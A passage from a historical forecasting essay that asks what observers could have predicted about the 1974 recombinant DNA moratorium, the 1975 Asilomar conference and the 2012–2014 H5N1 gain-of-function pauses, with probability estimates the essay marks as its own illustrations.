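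In late September 1972, almost two years before the letter, about 50 molecular biologists from 12 countries met in Basel, Switzerland, for a workshop on the enzymes that cut and modify DNA. They spent one evening discussing the construction of hybrid molecules and its "potential biohazards". So scientists outside Stanford and Cold Spring Harbor were also concerned.

In January 1973 Berg and others brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, the California conference centre that would host the better-known meeting of 1975. Although the 1973 meeting came between Pollack's phone call and the moratorium, much of what participants heard was reassuring. Experts reviewed the evidence and found no proven case of a known virus causing cancer in people. Millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. Lewis told Fredrickson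 that participants left less worried about laboratory viruses causing cancer.

Some were more worried about the drawbacks of safety measures. Francis Black of Yale said that even if five or ten people died, this "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research would save. Berg disagreed and compared inaction to playing Russian roulette with other people's welfare. Fredrickson writes that the proceedings did not mention recombinant DNA experiments, although Peterson's (2010) case study, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, says that they came up incidentally. A participant who went home in January 1973 would have had good reasons to expect the alarm to fade.

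The mood changed in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampton, New Hampshire. Gordon Conferences are private meetings where scientists discuss unpublished work, and participants may not use what they hear without the speaker's permission. Peterson reports that 143 scientists registered, 114 of them from the United States, and that 130 came.

On the Thursday, Boyer described an experiment with Cohen. They had used EcoRI to join two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and can pass to one another. Each plasmid contained a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and *E. coli* copied the combined ring. Somebody remarked that they could now put together any DNAs they wanted. (Time's *Doomsday* credits Cohen with the talk, but Fredrickson and Yi both name Boyer, and Cohen had wanted to keep the result quiet until publication.)

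That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The chairs found half an hour on Friday morning, when many participants had already left. Those who remained agreed to ask the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine to set up an expert panel, but only a slim majority favoured publicising the request. Singer and Söll then sent a draft of the letter to all the conference's participants and asked for their views. Again, there was strong support for sending the letter, but only a slim majority favoured publishing it in *Science*.

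The public's clearest advance sign of the moratorium was a letter published only after a close vote. With somewhat more opposition, the letter would have gone to the Academy privately. The Academy might still have turned to Berg, and his group might still have called for a halt, but outsiders would have had less warning.

### A letter, a toad and a newspaper story

The letter was cautious. In their draft to Philip Handler, the Academy's president, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote that some hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. This became "may prove hazardous" in the published version. In the draft, they suggested a study committee that could recommend "specific actions or guidelines should that seem necessary". That wording allowed for a halt, but they did not request one or suggest that one was likely.

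*Science* printed the letter on September 21, 1973 (Fredrickson gives September 13). An editorial in the same issue discussed a poll of public attitudes to institutions and concluded that friends of science had no grounds for "hysterical alarm". A reader would have had little reason to think biologists needed a dramatic gesture to calm an angry public.

Mostly only insiders knew what happened to the request over the next few months. Handler passed it to the Academy's new Assembly of Life Sciences. Paul Marks, who chaired one of the Assembly's divisions, supported a study but was as concerned about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards. Singer suggested Berg as leader. In early January 1974 Berg told the Assembly that he would invite fewer than ten people to a one-day planning meeting on how to review the dangers and benefits. Even someone who had read all this correspondence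 would have expected only a meeting to plan further discussions.

Meanwhile, the experiments were moving quickly. Cohen (2013) recalls in *DNA cloning* that he, Boyer and their colleagues published their first cloning paper in November 1973 and a paper on genes from unrelated bacteria a few months later. John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, had joined Cohen and Boyer without telling Berg. By October 1973, before either paper appeared, they had put DNA from the African clawed toad into *E. coli*, which copied it and transcribed it into RNA, the first step in using a gene.

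Morrow had chosen toad DNA partly because it seemed unlikely to raise safety concerns, but the experiment suggested that bacteria could copy genes from any animal and perhaps use them. Stanford's biochemists heard about the result that October. In November Mertz wrote to a colleague at MIT that the experiments really worked, adding "Think of the possibilities." The work did not become public until May 1974.

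Berg was also learning what experiments other scientists wanted to do. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a Distillations magazine article on his role, quotes him as saying that scientists phoned for materials and described "some kind of horror experiment". He said that when he asked whether they had thought about the risks, he found that they had not. This is a later recollection and may be too neat, but such calls would have told him about plans in the field that journal readers did not know about.

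The most prominent public signal that spring would have misled anyone trying to foresee the moratorium. David Baltimore, a virologist in Berg's planning group, told Victor McElheny of the *New York Times* about the toad experiment. McElheny's story described how bacteria might make insulin and other medical products but, Yi writes, did not mention biohazards. By the time it ran, Baltimore had privately agreed to ask for a halt to some gene cloning.

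### One day at MIT

Berg held his planning meeting at MIT on April 17, 1974. He had invited Baltimore, Watson, the microbiologist Daniel Nathans, Sherman Weissman, Norton Zinder and Richard Roblin. Herman Lewis of the National Science Foundation came as an observer. Singer could not attend.

The group first considered holding an international conference the following February, where researchers could discuss whether there were experiments that nobody should do. As they talked, they realised that February might be too late, because the technique had become so simple that someone could finish some of the most worrying experiments before then. Attempts to put pieces of herpes virus DNA into *E. coli* were imminent. Berg remembered Zinder saying that "if we had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

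The call for a halt was therefore meant, at least in part, to cover the ten months before the conference. If the group could have assembled the world's experts within a few weeks, it might not have asked anyone to stop in the meantime. This makes the form of the restraint particularly hard to predict from events before the group's meeting.

Peterson says that the participants started with different views. Baltimore and Roblin were ready to recommend a moratorium on a wide range of experiments, while some of the others felt that this would infringe on scientists' right to choose their own research. Everyone eventually agreed to defer work with animal viruses and with genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins. They disagreed about experiments that put random fragments of animal DNA into bacteria, because this category was much broader and the hazards varied.

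They were also unsure how other scientists would react. They knew of no earlier moratorium on specific experiments in a new field. The nearest parallel was a 1940 agreement among physicists to keep some nuclear results secret from the Axis powers. With no precedent, an outside forecaster would have had a base rate (the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened) close to zero, which justified a low probability but not zero. The 1972 plea about IVF had shown that a moratorium was at least thinkable.

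Only seven people took part in the discussion, so the guest list mattered. If two scientists who cared more about freedom of research had replaced Baltimore and Roblin, the meeting might have led to a conference and some guidelines, but no halt. Someone who knew whom Berg had invited could have made a better forecast than someone who knew only that he was holding a meeting. Roblin, for instance, had co-written an article on gene therapy in *Science* in 1972 and helped to lead a group on genetic engineering at an ethics institute. Watson would have been harder to predict, because he had tried to bully Lewis into sharing hazardous viruses but had also warned Congress about cloning.

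### What the letter asked for

The group's request appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974, as Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1: building new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, if those bacteria did not already have it. This type also included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combinations already existed in nature.
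- Type 2: joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other DNA that could copy itself.

The authors made three further recommendations. Researchers should "carefully" weigh any plan to join animal DNA to bacterial plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, because many animal cells contain sequences similar to those of tumour viruses. The NIH director should consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. Scientists from around the world should meet early in 1975. The authors conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their recommendations would hinder some worthwhile experiments.

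Most of the 1974 letter would not have surprised a careful reader of the 1973 letter. Singer and Söll had asked for a committee that might recommend guidelines, and the new letter proposed another committee, guidelines and a conference. But a forecaster who had predicted only a committee and guidelines would have missed the first recommendation, a moratorium on some experiments, which made the letter famous.

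The halt was also narrower than a "moratorium on recombinant DNA" suggests. The toad experiment fell outside both deferred types, so researchers could continue with similar work if they thought it through. That included unpublished work with fruit-fly DNA by David Hogness, Davis and Boyer, who all signed the letter. Type 2 did cover the experiment that Pollack had objected to in 1971 and Berg had given up. Somebody who knew about Berg's decision could have guessed fairly well what a halt would include, even with no idea that one was coming.

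Hogness, Davis, Boyer and Cohen had not been at MIT and signed the letter later. They were among the people best able to do the experiments, so their support made the request much more credible. Cohen signed even though he had submitted a disclosure of the cloning technique to Stanford's patent office on June 24, 1974, the first step towards a patent application that November. The two acts were compatible because the letter left most uses of the technique unrestricted, but an outsider who saw only the patent documents would probably have expected him not to sign.

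### Judging the three checkpoints

The group announced its recommendations at a press conference on July 18, eight days before *Science* printed them. The last checkpoint therefore has to fall in early July, when outsiders still did not know about them. There are two questions at each date: whether, by the end of 1975, recombinant DNA research would face any new guidelines, rules or halt, and whether, by the end of July 1974, prominent scientists would publicly ask their colleagues to defer experiments.

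In July 1973 an outsider could have read about the ethics of genetic engineering and, with enough training, about sticky ends in DNA. Neither the Gordon Conference vote nor the experiment that had prompted it was public. A participant in that conference knew far more, but a moratorium still depended on several uncertain events. Suppose the participant gave the Academy a 60% chance of convening a panel within the year, such a panel a 20% chance of recommending a halt, and that recommendation a 50% chance of being public by the end of July 1974. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 6%. Adding a little for other routes to a moratorium gives about 7%.

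By late April 1974, insiders knew far more than outsiders. Outsiders had the letter in *Science* and two published cloning papers, which made some kind of guidelines plausible, but there was no public sign of a halt. Those who had attended the MIT meeting knew they had decided to ask for one, and were unsure only whether the Academy would approve the text and how long that would take. A week before the meeting, they might have put the probability of a moratorium closer to 7% than to the 90% they could justify a week after it.

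In early July outsiders knew little more than they had in April, but the circle of insiders had grown. The British biochemist Hans Kornberg, who was between the two groups, wrote to Berg on June 11 that the letter by Singer and Söll had impressed him so much that he had brought it to the attention of committees in Britain (Kornberg 1974). He believed that Berg was taking a leading part in the matter, and he asked for help "rather urgently". A week later Berg told him in confidence about the coming appeal. At least one newspaper also knew the contents and was waiting for the journals to publish. Kornberg had noticed the right letter and identified the right person, as an excellent outside observer would, but he still needed a private reply to learn what was coming.

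The probabilities below are illustrations and do not come from any historical source.

| Checkpoint | Observer | Any new guidelines, rules or halt by the end of 1975 | Public request to defer experiments by the end of July 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1973 | Outsider | 10% | 1% |
| July 1973 | Insider | 50% | 7% |
| Late April 1974 | Outsider | 50% | 5% |
| Late April 1974 | Insider | 95% | 90% |
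| Early July 1974 | Outsider | 50% | 3% |
| Early July 1974 | Insider | 98% | 98% |

The outsider's estimate for a public request drops from April to July, even though the request was getting closer. With the deadline weeks away and no announcement yet, a sensible person would have lowered the estimate, and the cheerful story in the *New York Times* gave no reason to raise it. For a forecast made in late April, the outsider's Brier score would be 0.9025 and the insider's 0.01. That difference comes from what each of them knew, so it doesn't show who had better judgement.

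From September 1973, an outsider could reasonably have expected recombinant DNA research to face some kind of restraint, but could not have foreseen its form or timing. Insiders had earlier and much stronger grounds for expecting restraint, because they knew about Berg's decision in 1971, the Basel discussion and the mood at the Gordon Conference. But even they would have had difficulty predicting a worldwide appeal before they met at MIT.

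This judgement depends on how much weight Berg's earlier restraint deserves. It seems more likely that his history made him receptive to a halt, and that the urgency of particular experiments led to the decision. After the Academy chose him in the autumn of 1973, he spent months planning a discussion, and he arrived at MIT without a proposal to stop anything. If one instead sees his earlier restraint as proof that he would put caution ahead of discovery, a halt was likely as soon as he was chosen.

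### Did anyone predict a halt in print?

It is hard to find anyone who predicted the moratorium. Nirenberg advised people to refrain from reprogramming human cells, which was not yet possible, but he did not predict that they would. A 1972 medical journal editorial demanded a moratorium on IVF but could not predict whether doctors would agree.

The Congressional Research Service came closest to forecasting self-restraint. In November 1972 it argued that American law could not stop IVF research, because the most advanced work was taking place in England, but that concern among fellow scientists "may have some influence on the rate of progress". Such concern did lead to the recombinant DNA moratorium almost two years later, but the Service was writing about a different technology, and "some influence" is too vague to score as right or wrong.

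A forgotten prediction of the moratorium may still exist in a newsletter or newspaper column. Historians have concentrated on the people who took part, and an outsider who guessed correctly would have left little trace in Berg's correspondence. But one correct guess would not prove much unless it came with reasons or the same person had made other forecasts that could be checked.

In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) described the call for a moratorium as unprecedented and the public's awareness of the breakthrough as "sudden and unanticipated". He was writing after a Nobel Prize and three decades of praise for the episode, so his memory of how it felt is weak evidence. Documents from the time support his claim about the moratorium better than his claim about public awareness, since the public could already read about the technique in the letter of September 1973 and the newspaper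 story of May 1974.

At least one article, published in *Science* and mentioned by Distillations, warned that the public could curtail scientists' work if it began to doubt that they were acting responsibly. The article anticipated restrictions from outside the profession, but the first request to stop came from the people who had developed the technique.

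## Was it foreseeable that the moratorium would be obeyed, and how it would end at Asilomar?

In July 1974 nobody had strong grounds for expecting scientists around the world to obey the moratorium that Berg's group requested, and the group's own members had doubts. The organisers of the February 1975 conference expected participants to vote down their proposals, but only about four people opposed them. An outsider could have foreseen some of the outcome at least as well as the organisers did, particularly that NIH rules would replace the moratorium and that politicians would want a say.

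### Did everyone comply?

Participants and historians generally say that the moratorium was obeyed. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that many scientists objected to the restrictions and to the way the group had announced them, but that "the moratorium was universally observed". The National Library of Medicine agrees, and so does Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study meant to inform work on AI safety. But Grace relies mainly on what Berg wrote decades later, alone and with Singer. Organisers like Berg are likely to remember a success, and none of these accounts mentions anyone checking what laboratories were doing.

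The claim is probably still close to the truth. Molecular biologists had little to gain from a result they couldn't publish, and a paper on one of the deferred experiments would have exposed its authors to rivals who had waited. None of these histories mentions such a paper, though it would have been easier to try an experiment and tell no one.

Responses to the letter at the time also provide some evidence. About a month after it appeared, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent the signatories a 16-page reply and distributed hundreds of copies. Fredrickson quotes Curtiss's pledge to stop his ongoing Type 1 experiments and not to begin any of Type 2. Ephraim Anderson, a British plasmid expert, was less pleased. A word missing from the version in *Nature* made it look as if the signatories had banned his long-standing research, and he wrote to the journal wishing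 that they had put their statement "less pompously". His complaint was public, but it was not a refusal to comply.

David Baltimore, who had doubted that such a small group could bring about a moratorium, later explained that the group had asked for a halt only where it thought colleagues would readily see the reasons. It made a milder request about putting animal DNA into bacteria, because the arguments were more complicated and a strong demand might have lost it support. The group therefore limited what it asked for partly so that scientists would be more likely to comply.

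An earlier experience with Andrew Lewis's hybrid viruses would have supported Baltimore's doubts. The NIH had approved Lewis's plan to share the viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement on precautions, and according to Fredrickson a number of them failed to keep it. If researchers broke a written promise about a similar hazard, others might also ignore a request from Berg's group that they had never promised to follow. Fredrickson doesn't say when the agreements were broken, so it is unclear whether anyone could have used this evidence in July 1974.

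### Why scientists held back

The prediction that every laboratory will obey a moratorium is a strong one, because a single violation would make it false. Suppose that each laboratory able to do the experiments has a 2% chance of breaking the moratorium, whatever the others do. With ten laboratories, the chance that nobody breaks it is 0.98^10, or 82%. With 50 it is 36%, and with 200 it is 2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the small size of the field made a voluntary agreement easier. This advantage was already shrinking, because the new methods needed no special skill and suppliers sold all the materials.

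The field also depended on a few funders. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH provided more than 90% of research money at the time, and that the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute followed its lead. This helps explain why scientists later obeyed the safety guidelines, which the NIH made a condition of its grants. Funding explains less about the moratorium, which nobody enforced. Still, on the day the group held its press conference, the NIH director promised prompt action on the group's recommendations, so researchers had some reason to worry about offending the agency.

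Fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation for the moratorium, although it mattered at Asilomar. The law professor Roger Dworkin warned scientists about their liability on the last evening of the conference, seven months into the halt. By his account, they found the subject novel and frightening, so they probably weren't thinking about it when the halt began the previous July. Fear of legislation is a more plausible explanation, because Congress had already considered a commission on biomedical research, but most of the evidence for it also comes from the conference or later.

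The most convincing explanation for why scientists obeyed the moratorium is that the group had asked for only a short halt to a few kinds of experiment, and that several likely competitors had signed the letter. Any reader of *Science* could see both facts and, even without a precedent, could reasonably have put the chance of reaching the conference without a publicly known breach at somewhat above 50%.

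That explanation also means the episode can't show whether scientists would obey a moratorium that lasted five years instead of seven months. Watson later said that Asilomar had depressed him because he couldn't tell whether his experiments would be delayed by six months or several years.

### Weapons and patents

"Universally" can refer only to research that other scientists could see. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. Grace quotes a report that the use of recombinant DNA to engineer such weapons came to light after the Soviet Union fell. Neither Cobb nor Grace says that Soviet scientists did any of the deferred experiments during those seven months, so this doesn't prove a breach, but nobody outside the programme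 could have ruled one out.

Commercial interests were easier to discover, though few people knew of them. Stanford broke no promise when it applied for a patent in November 1974, but Cobb writes that Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the conference. Cobb argues that if the application had become public then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

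Yi describes how the news reached Berg's circle. Stanford's lawyer had asked John Morrow and another co-author of the early cloning papers to give up any claim to be inventors. Both refused, and Morrow wrote to Berg on January 23, 1975. In February a Stanford official reported on discussions with the university's biochemists about how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". They considered abandoning the application, but Stanford kept it, and most people at the conference didn't know about it. Even a participant who knew the science thoroughly could lack important information about the motives of others there.

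Scientists also didn't always obey the rules once more money was at stake. Yi reports that during the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that came out of Asilomar. Baltimore said that everyone in industry obeyed the rules, which may be true, since this breach happened at a university.

### Three and a half days in February

The organisers invited about 90 American scientists and 60 from 12 other countries, and Berg had the final say on the list. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Most of the scientists worked in fields that would benefit from the new technique. Grace cites criticism that the meeting had few public health experts and nobody representing environmental interests.

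The committee briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, the MIT biologist whose course had influenced Janet Mertz. Signer wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and the committee did not invite him. On the opening morning, February 24, Baltimore told participants that they would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or military uses. Berg and Singer later defended the narrow agenda by saying that time was short and such applications were speculative. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had more influence, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

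Three working groups had prepared proposals, or were meant to have done so:

- Richard Novick's group, on plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria, presented a long and cautious classification of experiments. Joshua Lederberg worried that it would harden into legislation.
- Aaron Shatkin's group, on animal viruses, arrived without realising that its report was due and wrote two pages. Most members thought that existing precautions for cancer viruses would usually be enough. Lewis wrote a minority report of one, asking everyone to wait for safer methods.
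- Donald Brown's group, on DNA from animals and other complex organisms, put experiments with random fragments of such DNA in its highest hazard class. This dismayed researchers who would need scarce high-security laboratories.

On the second day Watson called for an end to the moratorium without the kind of restrictions Novick's group wanted. Maxine Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. That afternoon Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on biological containment, which meant using bacteria and carriers of DNA that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The idea wasn't entirely new, but it offered an alternative to stopping an experiment or relying on physical barriers such as walls and gloves. A group of virus specialists worked late and had designed a safer carrier by morning.

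The lawyers spoke on the third evening. One of them, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) about a warning that if scientists didn't take the lead, "there would be others who would step in" who knew less and cared less about the field. Dworkin described lawsuits and suggested that even the secretary of labor might have authority over the scientists' laboratories. Berg remembered that some of the scientists "blanched". The organising committee then spent the night writing a statement.

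Participants received the statement on the last morning, with a deadline of noon. The organisers had decided against a vote because they thought they would lose, as one of them later admitted. Berg told the audience that the statement was the committee's own report to the National Academy of Sciences. But Brenner asked for a show of hands on whether work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and support was overwhelming. Further votes followed, and as the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for approval of the whole statement.

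One participant counted "somewhere about four hands" against the statement. Watson, Lederberg and Stanley Cohen voted no, and Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing its final wording. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky say they voted no too. If everyone's memory is correct, there were at least five votes against.

### From a halt to graded containment

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* replaced a short list of deferred experiments with a scale of precautions. In an annotated draft, the organisers proposed four levels.

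| Level | Examples of experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, filtered drains, reduced air pressure, weakened bacteria |
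| High | Experiments that could make an organism severely dangerous | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

They still wanted scientists to defer experiments with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, with toxin genes, and with very large quantities of bacteria able to make harmful products.

Berg had given up putting DNA from SV40 into bacteria in 1971, and the 1974 letter had covered such experiments. They could now go ahead at the moderate level. But someone who expected the conference simply to lift a ban would not have foreseen that restrictions on some other work would tighten. The 1974 letter had only urged scientists to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. Under the draft, a repeat of the toad experiment would probably have needed the low level, and an experiment with random pieces of mouse DNA the moderate one.

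On February 28, the day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. When the committee drafted permanent guidelines that summer, 48 biologists complained that the draft weakened the safety standards, and the committee revised it. The NIH issued the final version on June 23, 1976.

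### What the organisers misjudged

The objections the organisers heard over three days turned out to be a poor predictor of the vote. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Someone who complained about the rules for plasmids might therefore have been willing to accept the statement as a whole, and nobody could tell how many people felt this way until Brenner forced a vote. This resembles Kuran's account of hidden preferences, except that here most people may have been hiding their agreement.

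Cohen gave the opposite explanation, that colleagues who disagreed were afraid to say so. He said the meeting had an "almost religious fervor". If he was right, support was weaker than the show of hands suggested. A secret ballot would have helped to decide between these explanations. Under either one, even someone in the room would have struggled to predict the count.

Perhaps the organisers had been right until the lawyers changed people's minds. Berg believed that the legal session dramatically changed the outcome. But he was still reluctant to hold a vote the next morning, after everyone had heard the lawyers, so he probably also underestimated his support.

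In January 1975, an outsider could have justified, from public evidence alone, about a 75% chance that research would resume under NIH rules within months. Most participants wanted to do the experiments, which made an indefinite halt unlikely. They had also said publicly that some of the work might be dangerous, so it would have been awkward to resume it with no precautions. And in the 1974 letter, scientists had already asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines. This evidence would not have justified nearly as much confidence in an almost unanimous vote or in the details of containment.

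The historian Susan Wright goes further, arguing that the conference was meant to support an earlier decision to let the NIH develop voluntary controls. Biosafety Now, an advocacy group to which she belongs, quotes her in its article *spineless again*. The committee met the following day, which fits this interpretation. If it is correct, rules were likely whatever participants thought, and losing a vote would have mattered less than the organisers feared. The interpretation would not explain why so many scientists raised their hands.

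### Cambridge and Congress

Many scientists hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians away. In the summer of 1976, after hearings on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month ban. Maxine Singer had testified that the NIH guidelines were effective, but the council later extended the ban to six months and created a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. Similar disputes arose in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and at the Pasteur Institute in Paris.

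Members of Congress then drafted bills to control the research. Berg remembered a senator from Arkansas who admitted he didn't understand the science but called it the most dangerous work ever done in the country. No bill became law. Berg later attributed this to money, saying opposition faded once Genentech, the company that grew out of Herbert Boyer's work, showed that gene cloning could be a business. His explanation may be too simple, because Singer and other prominent researchers had also testified against the bills.

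The lawyers had told the scientists to expect political involvement. Harold Green said on the first day that the government would ultimately decide public policy, and Capron said that public bodies would insist on a say. They were right about this, but neither said when, where or in what form it would come. Brenner had warned that the government would interfere if the scientists did nothing. They did a good deal and still faced a local ban and several bills, which suggests that he was too optimistic about what self-regulation could prevent.

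The later relaxation of the rules was easier to foresee. The organisers wrote in their draft that standards should be strict at first and change as scientists learned more, and that many of the hazards might be less serious than they feared. Scientists at a 1977 conference dismissed the danger that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into an epidemic germ, and Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978, almost four years after Asilomar. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them.

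### Were the fears justified?

Grace concludes that the dangers the conference was meant to avert were "close to non-existent". *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) likewise calls the fears greatly overstated. Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health after millions of experiments.

This doesn't necessarily mean the scientists made a bad forecast. Berg told Grace that members of his committee thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none of them could say the risk was zero. People can reasonably take precautions against a disaster they consider unlikely. But Grace points out that people who put the risk even lower predicted better.

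It is harder to settle whether the scientists should have known better. In September 1974 Bernard Davis of Harvard wrote to Berg that bacteria already picked up foreign DNA in nature, including in the human gut. He argued that if the new combinations had any advantage, they would already be common, so only laboratory workers were likely to be at risk. At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that the standard strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for participants to consider such evidence properly.

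Grace found neither strong evidence that disaster had been close nor strong arguments for safety that scientists should have recognised in advance. Since most of the relevant scientists had thought the concern worth acting on, she tentatively sides with them. Her view seems fair for DNA from tumour viruses, about which they knew little. But it is too generous to the fear that ordinary laboratory *E. coli* would start an epidemic, because scientists already had data against it. However, scientists who now say the answer was obvious are making the kind of judgement that hindsight bias distorts most.

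The absence of harm also doesn't show that the precautions worked. Later experiments found that the supposedly disabled bacteria could survive by feeding on the remains of normal ones. Grace imagines a dangerous organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. The precautions would prevent half the harm if the organism caused only stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by about a month.

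## What could observers have known before the 2014 gain-of-function funding pause?

By mid-July 2014, anyone who followed the news could have expected some kind of official review of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Very few people could have known that the US government would stop funding such experiments on October 17. Federal officials had discussed the idea mostly among themselves, and the announcement surprised many researchers. Most of the field's leading scientists seem to have known little more than the public, unlike in 1974, when they had been the insiders.

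### The ferret experiments and a 60-day pause

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two research groups announced that they had made H5N1 viruses that could spread between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands led one group, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo led the other. An NIH institute had paid for both studies. Supporters thought the work would help people recognise a dangerous virus in nature. Critics feared that one of the new viruses might escape, or that somebody might copy the experiments to make a weapon.

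On December 20, 2011, the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the main conclusions without the details. It was following the advice of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts on research that people could misuse. The journals agreed, on condition that scientists who needed the details could get them, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

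A month later, on January 20, 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium. They would not try to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals or experiment with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier, Kawaoka and the advisory board's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea, partly on the model of the recombinant DNA moratorium. Fouchier, who said it was "a pity that it has come to this," acknowledged that they were worried the government would stop the research.

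The scientists who had done the controversial experiments signed the letter, much as Cohen and Boyer had signed Berg's. But the 2012 moratorium also had official support from the start. The NIH and other US agencies promised to abide by it, so an American laboratory that wanted to continue the experiments would have had trouble getting funding.

Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute that had funded the studies, called 60 days a reasonable start and said that researchers had not wanted an open-ended halt. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, a member of the advisory board, publicly doubted that 60 days would be enough to agree on an international policy, and he was right. In October 2012, the moratorium's organisers were still asking for its end in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012). By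 then, Dutch advisers had accepted the enhanced precautions in Fouchier's laboratory, while Canada had required its highest containment level for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people.

The moratorium, planned for 60 days, lasted about a year. It ended in January 2013 with another letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, which argued that the benefits of the work outweighed the risks because such a virus might arise in nature anyway.

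Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, had called suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of" and knew of only one earlier American case, the recombinant DNA moratorium. A forecaster in 2013 could count two suspensions in almost 40 years. The bird flu pause was better evidence because it involved the same scientists and the same experiments, but it could support opposite predictions. The researchers had been willing to stop under pressure, but they had also just decided to end their pause.

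### The accidents of summer 2014

For more than a year after the moratorium ended, most signs suggested that the work would continue. The US Department of Health and Human Services had a framework for deciding which influenza experiments to fund, and Kawaoka obtained government approval for more H5N1 transmission studies. But the critics had not given up. On May 20, 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued for safer approaches in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*.

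A series of accidents then gave them a much larger audience. In June a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax samples to other laboratories that lacked the right precautions, potentially exposing scores of workers. A few weeks later, Food and Drug Administration employees found forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. Reuters reported in August that investigators had discovered another CDC accident from March, when a laboratory sent a dangerous bird flu virus to an agricultural laboratory that had asked for a harmless one.

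None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. Someone reasoning from them alone would have predicted better training, more inspections and perhaps a search of old freezers. Joseph Kanabrocki, a member of the advisory board, later objected that such mistakes could happen in any laboratory that works with pathogens and that gain-of-function studies were starting to be blamed for problems they had not caused.

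The accidents weakened one of the main arguments for gain-of-function research, that the best laboratories could be trusted not to let a virus out. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014), White House official Andrew Hebbeler told the board that the incidents had raised fundamental questions about the safety assumptions behind funding decisions.

Laboratory accidents were common. Critics calculated that incidents with regulated pathogens had been occurring more than twice a week in American academic and government laboratories. In the summer of 2014, unusually, several came to light within weeks, at agencies the public expected to be careful. To foresee this trigger, an observer in 2013 would have had to predict the news coverage as well as the accidents.

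### Two statements, two weeks apart

On July 14, 2014, 18 scientists and other experts calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group (2014) issued a statement on "potential pandemic pathogens". They wanted researchers to curtail experiments that create such pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits, and a comparison with safer approaches. They suggested a modern version of the Asilomar process as a starting point.

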